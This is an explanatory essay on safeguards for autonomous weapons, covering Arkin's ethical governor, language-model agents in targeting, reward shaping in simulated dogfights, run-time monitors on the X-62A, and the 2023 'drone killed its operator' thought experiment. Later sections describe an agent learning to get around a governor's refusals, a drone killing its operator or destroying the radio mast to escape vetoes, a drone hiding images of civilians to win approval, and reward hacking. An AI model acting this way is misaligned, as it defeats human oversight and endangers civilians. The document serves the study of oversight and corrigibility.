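The Navy has gone ahead with arming the boats. Barrett (2026) reports in *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* that on 17 July 2026 a GARC targeted the hulk of the USS Peleliu off Hawaii in its first live-fire exercise. That month US forces also sent three Corsairs against a submarine and ship maintenance facility at Bandar Abbas in Iran, the first American use of sea drones in combat. Barrett does not report how much of either attack the boats carried out by themselves. If a dozen armed boats idled as the boats did in May 2025,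 the crews sent to tow them in would spend the night beside live warheads, relying on each boat to have disarmed itself even though it had rejected its other orders.

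## Arkin's ethical governor: software that can veto an attack

The failsafes on torpedoes, drones and boats limit where and when a weapon may attack, or who may order an attack. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed a failsafe that checks whether each attack would be lawful. In 2006 he took the idea to the US Army, which gave him $300,000 over three years, according to *Communications of the ACM*. He described the result in technical reports and in a 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*.

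The project began with an opinion survey. Arkin (2009), in *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, reports that 56% of respondents objected to an autonomous robot taking human life, but 59% thought such a robot should have the right to refuse an order it found unethical. The sample leaned towards young, well-educated men who liked technology, so the results are weak evidence of what the general public thinks.

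### From proposal to permission

The governor sits between the robot's controller, which decides what to do, and the hardware that does it. Arkin named it after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, define it formally. Let P be the set of all responses the robot could make, and P-unethical the set of lethal responses that break the rules. For every proposed response ρ, the governor has to ensure that

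ρ ∉ P-unethical

If a proposal fails this test, the governor replaces it with an acceptable alternative or with the null response, ø, which means holding fire.

The governor applies two sets of constraints. C-forbidden contains prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, which are a commander's orders about when to use force. C-obligate contains the mission's obligations, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged". Each constraint has a description for people and a logical form for the machine. The prohibition on attacking cultural property applies when this is true:

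TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

"Discriminated" means that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. The algorithm then runs in this order:

1. Confirm that the robot has authority to use lethal force, that military necessity exists and that a person has accepted responsibility.
2. Compare the certainty of the identification, λ, with a threshold, τ, set before the mission. If λ is too low, the robot can look again from elsewhere.
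3. Evaluate every prohibition. If any is true, block the attack and report the reason. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, call friendly forces to take a prisoner.
4. Evaluate the obligations. If none is true, hold fire.
5. Search for a weapon and release position that keep collateral harm acceptable. If there is none, hold fire.
6. Attack.

An attack must therefore be both permissible and required by the robot's orders. Adding a prohibition can only reduce the number of attacks, and adding an obligation can only increase it.

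A missing fact also has opposite effects under the two kinds of constraint. If a cemetery isn't on the robot's map, the robot will presumably treat the statement about a nearby landmark as false, and the attack can go ahead. But if a fact needed for an obligation is missing, the robot holds fire.

### Choosing a weapon

The search in step 5 starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. For each release position that would work, the software checks the prohibitions again and estimates the casualties and damage. It keeps the least harmful position and compares the harm with a limit that depends on the target's importance:

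| Military necessity of the target | Most collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

If even the best position exceeds the limit, the software tries a less effective weapon. It stops at the first weapon that has an acceptable position, so it can fail to find a less harmful attack that uses a weaker weapon.

### Two simulated attacks

Arkin's team tested the governor on a simulated drone, whose controller they had programmed to attack every enemy it identified. In one scenario the drone found enemy fighters at a funeral. They were inside a zone where it was allowed to attack, but the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocked the attack. The team based the scenario on a 2006 incident in which the US military made the same decision, declining to bomb Taliban fighters at a funeral.

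In another scenario, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor rejected a release position for a 500-pound bomb that would have damaged the hospital. It chose one that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. In the team's invented weapon data, the bomb was 90% effective against a convoy and could hurt civilians up to 2,000 feet away. A Hellfire missile, which the drone also carried, was 20% effective and could hurt civilians up to 20 feet away. The missile would probably have spared the taxi, but the governor stopped searching once it had settled on the bomb.

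Both scenarios assumed that the drone had correctly recognised the enemy and the protected places. Arkin and colleagues acknowledged that sufficiently accurate recognition was "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". The simulations show that the rules produce the intended result when recognition is correct, but not how often it would be correct in a war.

### Signing for the robot

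The philosopher Robert Sparrow had objected that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a war crime committed by a fully autonomous robot. In response, *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) presents the design of a responsibility adviser, a program that the operator must work through before a mission. It checks the operator's identity and training. The operator then chooses a mission that a commander has approved, accepts its obligations one by one, reviews any prohibitions that have changed since training, and types their name to accept responsibility.

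In the only test they report, an experimenter played a naive user and the program displayed the right rules. This doesn't show that real operators would make better decisions after reading those rules. A signature identifies who accepted responsibility, but it doesn't show whether that person could have foreseen what the robot would do.

The operator can stop an attack immediately, without anyone else's approval. To force an attack that the governor has blocked, two people, ideally the operator and a superior, must give coded authorisation. The operator must first tick off each rule the attack would break, and the system reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. The designers included the override because the political theorist Michael Walzer argues that leaders may break the laws of war to prevent an "imminent catastrophe".

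*Algorithmic moral control of war robots* objects that Arkin's governor involves a clash of interests that Watt's did not. The owner of a steam engine wants it to stay within its limits, but an army may want to take a shot that its governor blocks. Arkin and colleagues had partly anticipated this problem. They advised against using the override and thought it might be wise to leave it out, so that the system could "only err on the side of not firing". But even without an override, the governor would allow an attack on a bus that the robot had mistaken for a troop carrier.

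The way they combine the two signals creates another problem. They use an "exclusive or", in which the override reverses whatever the governor has decided:

| Governor's decision | Override | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | Off | Hold fire |
| Hold fire | On | Weapon can fire |
| Permit | Off | Weapon can fire |
| Permit | On | Hold fire |

Suppose an operator turns on the override to stop an attack. The target then drives up to a hospital, so the governor withdraws its own permission. If the override is still on, the weapon can now fire. The two-person rule prevents this only if the system checks it again whenever the governor's decision changes. The Patriot battery that shot down an F/A-18 in 2003 had a similar flaw, because the effect of an order depended on a mode that the officer had lost track of. Separate signals for stopping and releasing would be safer:

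weapon can fire = (governor permits OR two people release) AND NOT stop

### Compared with a frightened soldier

Arkin claims only that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, not that they would do so perfectly. He gives several reasons in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. A robot need not protect itself, so it can wait until it is more certain. It has no fear or anger, may have better sensors, and can combine information faster. It could also report violations by the soldiers around it. It need not force new information to fit what it already expects, a human failing that Arkin thinks contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

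He also cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants. Asked about reporting a comrade who had hurt or killed an innocent civilian, 60% of marines and 45% of soldiers did not agree that they would do so. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat people.

The Patriot shootdown of the British Tornado, which a short delay might have prevented, gives this argument mixed support. With no crew at risk, an uncrewed battery could have waited, unless it was also protecting people nearby. But the software made the original mistake, so automation doesn't necessarily prevent premature conclusions. The survey shows that soldiers often fall short, but there are no comparable figures for robots.

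Sparrow (2016) also questions the standard in *Robots and respect*. A robot that wrongly kills fewer civilians than human soldiers do still wrongly kills civilians. Calling such a robot ethical assumes that the overall outcome is what matters, which many moral theories deny.

### Perception, proportionality and "guilt"

*Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* (2013) argues that sensors may detect a human but reveal little else. The law doesn't give programmers a usable definition either, because it defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. Sparrow adds that in some places men carry weapons as a matter of honour, and that old tanks stand in playgrounds for children to climb on.

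Machines have since become much better at recognising objects, and drones such as Kargu-2 carry software to distinguish people from vehicles. But recognising a rifle doesn't establish that its owner is a fighter. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), Arkin replied that robots should operate only in narrow situations, mainly in wars between states. He expected success there, "but not soon and not easily", and supported a moratorium in the meantime. Sparrow accepts that some narrow uses could satisfy the usual rules on choosing targets, but he still favours a ban because he thinks letting robots choose whom to kill fails to respect the enemy's humanity.

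*Wishful Mnemonics* also distinguishes two problems of proportionality, the rule that an attack must not cause civilian harm that is excessive for its military advantage. The easy problem is choosing and aiming a weapon to limit the harm, and the hard one is deciding whether the advantage justifies an attack at all. Arkin's search addresses the easy problem. He answers critics more generally that a robot doesn't need a human's full moral faculties. His design leaves much of the hard judgement to whoever sets the target's military necessity and the limits in the table, but they set these in advance, without knowing who will be near the target when the robot finds it.

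Critics also object to words like "ethical" and "guilt". Arkin's team gave the robot a guilt score, which rises when an attack does more harm than expected or when people criticise it. As the score rises, the robot loses access to its weapons, starting with the most destructive. At the maximum score of 100, it can't fire again until people have reviewed the mission.

In one simulation, a bomb killed two civilians and damaged a building, although the robot had predicted no such harm. The deaths themselves counted for 2 points, exceeding the permitted level of civilian casualties for 50, and excess damage to buildings for 25. Multiplying the total by 0.75 for the importance of the mission gives about 58 points, before subtracting any threshold. The team chose the weights arbitrarily, but with these values, civilian deaths within the permitted level would barely affect the score.

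*Wishful Mnemonics* suggests "weapons disabler" as a more neutral name for the "guilt" mechanism and compares it to a thermostat. Arkin and colleagues agree that the robot feels nothing and say that "guilt" refers only to the variable. The mechanism could be a useful failsafe because it limits how many times a robot can repeat a mistake. But it works only if the robot or a person detects the harm, and a robot that mistakes civilians for fighters may record their deaths as a success.

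### Language-model agents in the kill chain

Arkin's team kept most forms of machine learning out of the governor so people could inspect its rules. Armed forces now want to use agents built on large language models, which plan their own steps, use software tools and keep working until they reach a goal. In January 2026 the Pentagon's AI strategy called for developing agents for tasks up to "kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it.

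Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that some of these agents are unsuitable for that role. She is mainly concerned with agents that merge sensor data or manage a battle. Such an agent decides for itself whether it has enough evidence and when to consult a person. It might remember that tree shade once changed a vehicle's apparent colour, and so accept a less certain identification next time. It also interprets its instructions, including any rule about when to ask for help, and breaks a commander's goal into smaller goals of its own.

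A person might still approve every strike. Davidovic compares that person to a prosecutor who charges an innocent suspect because a police officer left out the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor made the decision, but the officer's omission explains it. She doesn't think testing before deployment solves this, because an agent's plans change with its circumstances. People couldn't supervise the agent in real time either, because there is too much data to follow without another AI system.

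Her argument is conceptual and doesn't rest on trials of such agents. She notes that there is no public evidence that Anduril's Lattice, her main example of a system that does this work, has a language model at its core. Patriot crews faced a similar problem in 2003, when they relied on an icon that conventional software had chosen. Investigators could examine Patriot's criteria afterwards, but an agent that changes its standard of evidence from case to case would be harder to investigate.

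Davidovic considers a ban unrealistic. She recommends better testing, limits on how far human judgement can be removed from the outcome, and some controls that don't depend on a language model to interpret them.

### Checking the agent's facts

A governor with fixed rules could be one of those controls, but it would still need the relevant facts. Suppose an agent proposes an attack on four enemy trucks, reports 97% certainty and lists no civilians nearby. The governor finds that no prohibition applies and one obligation does, so it permits the attack. If the agent had discarded a video feed showing a bus beside the trucks, the governor, like the prosecutor, would not have that evidence.

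The governor can check only information it can obtain independently. It could compare the target's coordinates with a stored map of hospitals or calculate a bomb's blast radius itself, but a map couldn't show whether the people in a truck are fighters or are trying to surrender.

A governor with its own sensors would catch more of the agent's mistakes. Suppose an agent proposes 50 attacks near civilians and fails to report the civilians in five of them. A governor that relies on the agent's reports will miss all five. If the governor has its own camera and software that miss civilians 20% of the time, only one of the five should get through on average, provided the two systems fail independently. If smoke blinds both, all five could still get through.

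In Arkin's design, the robot's planner also receives the constraint that blocked an attack, so that it can find a lawful alternative. An agent with memory could use this to learn which facts lead to a refusal. It might wait for the trucks to leave the hospital, or re-examine the same images and settle on a lower estimate of the number of civilians. An agent could do this without any hostility to the operator if its goal favoured completing the attack. The governor could guard against this by requiring new sensor data before reconsidering a proposal.

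A stricter governor would also block any attack without evidence that no civilians are present. If the separate sensors could confirm the absence of civilians at only 60% of the other 950 targets, the governor would block 380 lawful attacks that endangered no civilians. Run-time assurance is easier for fighter-piloting software trained by machine learning, because a monitor can measure an aircraft's altitude directly, while no instrument measures whether someone is a civilian.

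## Learned fighter pilots and the monitors that override them

In August 2020, DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, held a three-day contest of simulated dogfights to find out whether software could learn close-range air combat. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe in *AlphaDogfight Trials* how their laboratory at Johns Hopkins University ran it. Eight teams, which had started less than a year earlier, each entered a program. Heron Systems, a small company, beat Lockheed Martin 16 to 4 in the final. Its program then won all five fights against an experienced F-16 pilot who had graduated from the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course.

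The contest was much easier than a real fight. The simulator gave each program the position, speed and attitude of both aircraft with no sensor error. The only other aircraft in the sky was always the enemy, so the programs never had to identify a target.

### Scoring a dogfight

The strongest programs used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy from a reward function by trial and error. They started with more or less random stick and throttle movements and improved over many simulated fights.

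Lockheed's team published its reward function. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, explain that the simulator had no bullets. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was in its firing zone, a cone 2° wide that ran from 500 to 3,000 feet in front of its nose. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

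(3,000 − d) / 2,500

so a shot from 500 feet did five times as much damage as one from 2,500 feet. An aircraft lost when its health ran out or when it flew below 1,000 feet.

Damage alone is a poor teacher. At its far end the cone is only about 105 feet across, so an untrained program almost never gets its opponent inside it and has nothing to learn from. Lockheed's engineers therefore added terms that score the steps towards a good shot, which is known as reward shaping. They trained three policies with different mixtures of these terms, and a fourth that chose among the three ten times a second. The main terms were:

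| Term | What it scores | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Penalty for pointing the nose away from the opponent | 0 to −1 |
| Position | Reward for sitting behind the opponent, penalty for being in front of it | +1 to −1 |
| Own shot | Reward for having the opponent in the firing zone | Up to about +3.7 |
| Opponent's shot | Penalty for being in the opponent's firing zone | Down to about −3.9 |
| Altitude | Penalty for flying low, half of it at 1,300 feet | 0 to −4 |
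| Too close | Penalty for nearly overrunning an opponent from behind | 0 to −2 |

The two shot ranges are for the most aggressive policy. The reward had no separate term for survival, but the penalties for being shot at and for flying low had much the same effect.

A penalty discourages an action without forbidding it. At 1,300 feet the altitude term subtracts 2 points, while a well-aimed shot from 1,200 feet away gives the aggressive policy about 3.7, so at that moment staying low and taking the shot scores higher. Pope and colleagues tested 13 versions of their program in 300 fights each. One early version lost seven of its fights by dropping below the 1,000-foot floor, although its reward included the altitude penalty. The version they entered in the final lost none that way, so training reduced the problem, but the method did not rule it out.

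They also found that the same trained network gave slightly different outputs on different graphics chips. The differences were about one part in a million, but at 50 actions a second they could add up enough to turn a win into a loss. The team fixed this by cutting off the extra decimals. Passing a safety test on one computer is therefore weaker evidence that a network will behave safely on another than it would be for ordinary software.

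### Head-on at 100 feet

According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*, Heron's program won by turning straight towards its opponent, firing as the two aircraft rushed at each other, and veering away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. Air Force and Navy training rules normally keep pilots at least 500 feet apart and forbid them to face off directly. A pilot who destroys an enemy at such short range may also fly into the debris. Heron's program scored 213 kills against other programs and lost 16 times.

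Lockheed's reward function shows how a score can produce this behaviour, though Heron's may have differed. The rewards for two of Lockheed's three policies had no position term, so these policies lost no points for being in front of the enemy, and they learned to attack from every side, including head-on. In a head-on pass, each aircraft can be in the other's firing zone. At 1,500 feet, the aggressive policy gained about 3.5 points for its own aim and lost about 3.4 for its opponent's. These nearly cancel, so the pass favours whichever side aims more steadily, and a program with perfect information aims very steadily.

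Under the contest's published rules, an aircraft lost health when it took gun damage or flew too low, but not when it collided with the other aircraft. Lockheed's "too close" term applied to only one of the three policies, and only when that policy was chasing from behind.

A designer could add a collision penalty, but it would have to be large enough. Suppose a head-on pass wins 80% of fights and causes a collision in 2%, while a more cautious tactic wins 60% and never collides. If a win is worth 1 point and a collision costs C, the program will still prefer the head-on pass unless

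0.8 − 0.02 × C < 0.6

which means that C must be more than 10. DeMay and colleagues warn that shaped rewards often encourage behaviour that is unintended or against the spirit of the game. For their own practice opponents they relied instead on a series of progressively harder tasks.

People often make the same point with the older story of EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that helped to design the winning fleet in a 1981 spaceship wargame tournament. The fleet list that collins355 posted on a game publisher's forum, in *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, has 96 ships, 75 of them armoured missile ships with little agility, although popular accounts describe a swarm of agile little ships. Later retellings also say that EURISKO's fleet sank its own damaged ships so that they would not slow down the rest, usually in a second tournament in 1982. This would be a striking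 case of a score that rewards attacks on one's own side, but those retellings are the only basis for it. *Note to Self* (2025), a hobby blog that has tried to check the details, warns that the episode is "drifting into the legend and folklore territory". The evidence from AlphaDogfight is much firmer, because both the scoring rules and the resulting tactics are on record.

### From the simulator to a real F-16

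DARPA moved its learned pilots into a real aircraft in December 2022. Its *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes several flights over a few days at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The aircraft was the X-62A, or VISTA, an F-16 that the Air Force has modified to test flight-control software. In September 2023, the X-62A fought practice dogfights against a human-piloted F-16.

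By then, the rules had changed from those of the 2020 simulations. The Washington Times (2024) notes that the simulator program had not been trained to follow pilot safety rules. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the early simulations also had no rule against overloading the airframe, and the team added one before live flight. In a video cited by Breaking Defense (2024), DARPA said that the X-62A never violated human norms for safe flight. Its closest approach was about 2,000 feet, compared with Heron's 100 feet.

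*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights. Safety pilots on board could independently disengage the AI, but never had to during the dogfights. Air & Space Forces Magazine places the 21 flights before the dogfights and reports that nobody had to take over during those earlier flights either. The Air Force classified the results of the dogfights, so the winner is not public.

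No takeovers in 21 flights is encouraging but limited evidence. If 13% of such flights needed a takeover, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 21 flights. The software also changed so much between flights that the flights were not 21 tests of the same pilot.

A safety pilot may also have very little time to react. Kohler gives a speed of 1,200 miles per hour for the closest nose-to-nose passes. If that was the closing speed, the two aircraft would cover 2,000 feet in a little over a second. A pilot can't wait that long to see whether the software will turn the aircraft away, so the tests depended on catching trouble earlier and on automatic protection.

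### A simple program in charge of a complex one

Automatic protection of this kind is a form of run-time assurance, which has four parts:

1. An untrusted controller, such as a learned policy, flies the aircraft. Nobody has to prove that it is safe.
2. A monitor repeatedly compares the aircraft's state with a limit, such as a minimum altitude.
3. A backup controller can perform a simple manoeuvre that engineers have verified, such as levelling the wings and pulling up.
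4. A switching rule determines when the backup takes over and when it hands control back.

F-16s already carry a system like this for human pilots. It predicts whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground and, if so, rolls it level and pulls up. The same arrangement suits learned controllers because engineers can replace the untrusted controller without repeating the verification. The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the X-62A's "safety trip" system with letting its team update AI pilots after a flight and fly them again within hours.

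The switching rule is the hardest part to get right. If the monitor acts too late, the backup can't save the aircraft, and if it acts too early, the aircraft can't fight. One solution is a control barrier function. Let h be the aircraft's height above a chosen floor. The monitor allows any command as long as

rate of change of h ≥ −a × h

where a is a constant that the designer chooses. The rule permits a fast descent high up and an ever slower one near the floor. With a = 0.1 per second, an aircraft descending at 100 metres per second satisfies the rule only while h is at least 1,000 metres. At that height the monitor must act. At 500 metres it allows a descent of 50 metres per second, at 100 metres only 10, and at the floor none at all. An aircraft that descends as fast as the rule allows halves its height about every seven seconds and never reaches the floor.

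A larger a gives the pilot more freedom but demands a harder pull-up. At the moment the monitor acts, the aircraft needs an upward acceleration of a times its rate of descent. For a descent of 100 metres per second:

| a (per second) | Height at which the monitor acts | Upward acceleration needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2,000 m | 5 m/s², about 0.5 g |
| 0.1 | 1,000 m | 10 m/s², about 1 g |
| 0.2 | 500 m | 20 m/s², about 2 g |
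| 0.5 | 200 m | 50 m/s², about 5 g |

These accelerations are in addition to the 1 g that holds the aircraft up in level flight, and are calculated as if the aircraft responds instantly. If it takes one second to respond, it loses another 100 metres, which matters little at 1,000 metres but is half the remaining height at 200.

### Fourteen attempts to break the limits

The barrier condition by itself doesn't show that the aircraft can obey it. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, deal with this by looking ahead. Their monitor, Guardrails, keeps simulating what would happen if the backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, began now. It finds the smallest safety margin along that simulated path. Instead of switching abruptly, it then mixes the two sets of commands:

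command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

When the margin is large, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. As the margin falls to zero, λ rises to 1.

The team ran 14 tests of Guardrails on the X-62A over five flights in September 2024. A human pilot deliberately tried to fly through an imaginary floor at 18,700 feet, a ceiling at 22,700 feet and a vertical boundary, sometimes several at once. Guardrails kept the aircraft within all three every time. The acceleration exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g because the aircraft did not respond exactly as the model predicted. Near the altitude limits, the aircraft bobbed up and down as the pilot and the backup gave opposing commands.

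The mathematical guarantee applies to a simplified model of the aircraft, a single point flying without wind, so the flight tests are needed to show that the real aircraft behaves similarly. In those tests the monitor supervised a human pilot, not a learned one. The evidence for learned controllers comes from simulation. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) applied a similar monitor to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, and the monitor steered a simulated X-62A away from another aircraft.

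Avoiding another fighter is harder than staying above an altitude floor. Suppose h is the distance between two aircraft minus a 500-foot (152-metre) safety margin, and they approach head-on at 1,200 miles per hour, or 536 metres per second. With a = 0.1, the monitor would step in when they were about 5.5 kilometres apart, six times the maximum range of the simulated gun. That would prevent Heron's tactic, but also most other dogfighting. With a = 1, it would wait until they were about 690 metres apart, but slowing the approach fast enough would then take about 55 g, which no fighter can survive. A useful monitor therefore has to track how fast the distance is shrinking and also predict whether the aircraft will pass each other safely.

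### What the monitor can't measure

A run-time monitor can enforce limits on altitude, speed, acceleration, distance and area, as long as its model of the aircraft is good enough and nobody spoofs its sensors.

The monitor cannot guarantee that the target is an enemy. It can enforce a height limit because a sensor measures height, its rate of change is known and the aircraft can climb, but hostility has no equivalent sensor, rate of change or corrective manoeuvre. A designer could set h to the classifier's confidence minus 0.95 and block any shot for which h is negative, but the monitor would then rely on the same kind of untrusted software it is meant to check.

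Learned pilots have only recently begun to use real sensors. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that X-62A tests had left out real-world sensors, contested environments and uncooperative opponents. The Air Force has since filled part of this gap. In April 2026, AI pilots used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept another aircraft, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with mission systems upgrades*. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed* counts 27 intercepts over eight flights. But an infrared sensor detects heat, which friendly and enemy aircraft both produce, so a successful intercept doesn't show that the software could tell them apart.

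### Who gives the order to fire

The Air Force now has more than one aircraft for testing learned pilots. DARPA (2026) announced in July that AI had flown an F-16, one of a group of ordinary fighters fitted with an autonomy kit. A human pilot stays in the cockpit and can switch between human and AI control. DARPA next plans to test several AI pilots together in fights beyond visual range, where identifying targets depends even more on sensors.

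Uncrewed combat aircraft are also close to service. The Air Force has ordered into production two types meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. In September 2026 Trevithick (2026), in *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*, reported on the YFQ-42A's flights with crewed aircraft. Newdick (2026), in *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*, reported similar flights by the YFQ-44A, though a true demonstration of teamwork was still to come.

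The YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile in mid-2026, and the YFQ-42A fired one in November. Stassis (2026) reports in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* that the November shot was at a "digital target", so it tested the launch but not the choice of a real aircraft to attack. A missile shot from an uncrewed aircraft also does not show that a learned policy was flying it.

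Public accounts of these tests suggest that a human operator orders a launch, but give few details. Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, quotes the Air Force as saying that earlier flights with inert weapons had checked that "operator commands were executed precisely by the platform". This doesn't specify whether the operator finds the target or approves one proposed by the software, or what the aircraft does if the link fails before the shot. If a person selects each target, the aircraft is only semi-autonomous, even if software does all the flying.

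The veto will also change as learned pilots move into uncrewed aircraft. On the X-62A, a safety pilot sits in the aircraft and can disengage the software. With an uncrewed fighter, the person in charge may be flying another aircraft while supervising several drones over a radio link. A run-time monitor can keep the drone away from the ground and other aircraft, which would leave the operator more time to check the target. But the operator, like the Patriot crews, would still need evidence independent of the software proposing the shot, and might have even less time to weigh it.

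None of Lockheed's published reward terms involved an operator, so its program had no incentive to act against one. Giving a human a veto over rewarded kills could create that incentive.

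## The drone that killed its operator in a thought experiment

In May 2023 a US Air Force colonel told a conference in London about a drone that earned points for destroying targets and killed its operator for vetoing some of them. Nobody had run such a simulation, though many people thought he was describing a real one. The incentive in the story is still worth taking seriously, because it follows from simple arithmetic and AI researchers had been trying to remove it since at least 2010.

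### What Colonel Hamilton said

Colonel Tucker Hamilton was the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations and had worked on the system that pulls F-16s up before they hit the ground. Robinson and Bridgewater (2023) reported his talk in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, under the heading "AI – is Skynet here already?" They wrote the report for the Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the conference.

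As Hamilton told it, "we" were training a drone in simulation to destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a person making the final decision on each attack. The drone got points for destroying sites, but the operator sometimes said no. The drone then killed the operator "because that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective". The trainers taught the drone that it would lose points for killing the operator, so it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders instead.

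The Air Force denied the story on 2 June. Navy Times' *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023) quotes its spokesperson saying it "has not conducted any such AI-drone simulations". The same day, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators...*, the Society added a notice that Hamilton had "mis-spoke" and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. Hamilton added that the Air Force had never run the experiment and would not need to in order to see that the outcome was plausible. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was...* pointed out that headquarters might not have known about an obscure test at Hamilton's base in Florida, but that doesn't explain why Hamilton himself retracted the story.

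Experts disagreed with Hamilton about how plausible the scenario was. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, says in DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled...* (2023) that it could not have happened as described, and that the Pentagon's review process would have caught it. Paul Scharre, who helped develop the Pentagon's policies on autonomous systems, said that learning programs often do surprising things because they follow instructions literally or find a loophole in the reward, but rarely because they understand their situation and turn on their controllers. He gave the example of a program that learned to pause Tetris just before it lost.

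Scharre's point is a stronger objection to Hamilton's description of the drone as having "started realizing" things than to the logic of his story. Just as a program can learn to pause Tetris without understanding what losing is, a drone might learn to destroy a radio mast without understanding what an operator is, if doing so had raised its score in training.

### Ten targets and a veto

Suppose the drone finds ten targets worth one point each, and the operator approves each attack with probability 0.7. The drone hits everything it attacks, so if it obeys, it expects 7 points. If it kills the operator first and can then attack freely, it gets 10 points minus a penalty K. Killing the operator scores higher if

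10 − K > 7

so a penalty above 3 deters it. But a penalty that is large enough for one mission may be too small for another. With n targets and an approval rate of a, K has to exceed n × (1 − a). A hundred targets would therefore require a penalty above 30. The penalty also has to be largest when the operator vetoes most often, which is when the drone's choice of targets is worst.

Destroying the radio mast carries no penalty. Whether it earns points depends on the drone's lost-link logic, the rules designers set for what it does when it receives no signal. The drone gets 10 points if it is designed to proceed without a signal and none if it is designed to stop.

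| Scoring and silence rule | Obey | Kill the operator | Destroy the mast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every kill scores; silence means proceed | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Every kill scores; silence means proceed; penalty of 5 for killing the operator | 7 | 5 | 10 |
| Every kill scores; silence means stop; penalty of 5 for killing the operator | 7 | −5 | 0 |
| Only approved kills score; no penalty | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Vetoed targets also score; silence means proceed; no penalty | 10 | 10 | 10 |

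The story works only if the operator's "no" prevents the drone from firing but the lack of an answer doesn't. A drone that could ignore a "no" would earn its 10 points by firing anyway and have no reason to attack its operator. The War Zone similarly asked whether a drone that needed approval for each strike must have been able to rewrite its own rules. It also asked why the designers would deduct points for attacking friendly forces when they could have ruled such attacks out, for example with a geographic limit.

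Making silence mean "stop" gives the drone a reason to protect the link, because it can't score without the link. Scoring only approved kills has a similar effect, even if the drone is physically able to fire without approval. In both cases, the drone still gains from a more compliant operator. Suppose the drone chooses which images to send, and it could raise the approval rate from 0.7 to 0.9 by leaving out those that show civilians. Its expected score would rise from 7 points to 9, and a penalty for killing the operator would not apply. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) makes the general point that a machine can reduce the chance of a veto without harming anyone.

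Designers could instead give the drone one point for each target the operator vetoes. Obeying would then earn it 7 points for kills and 3 for vetoes, the same 10 it would get with no operator. The drone would gain nothing by attacking the operator or the mast, but it would also gain nothing by protecting the veto. If using fuel lowered its score and destroying the mast opened a slightly shorter route, it would destroy the mast.

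### Paying a machine to accept shutdown

The idea of compensation comes from *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010). Armstrong imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI if it turned against humanity. A capable AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed adjusting the AI's utility function so that it valued its own destruction exactly as much as success, and so had no reason to interfere with the detonator.

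Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) studied the broader problem in *Corrigibility*. They call a system corrigible if it tolerates or helps people's attempts to change it or shut it down. It must not deceive or manipulate those people, and it should repair broken safety measures or at least report the failure. Any new systems it builds must also be corrigible.

Soares and colleagues doubt that penalties can achieve this, and compare them to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. A penalty for deception gives a machine a reason to search for ways of influencing people that its designers' definition of deception doesn't cover. Hamilton's drone found such a gap, because it was penalized for killing the operator but not for destroying the mast.

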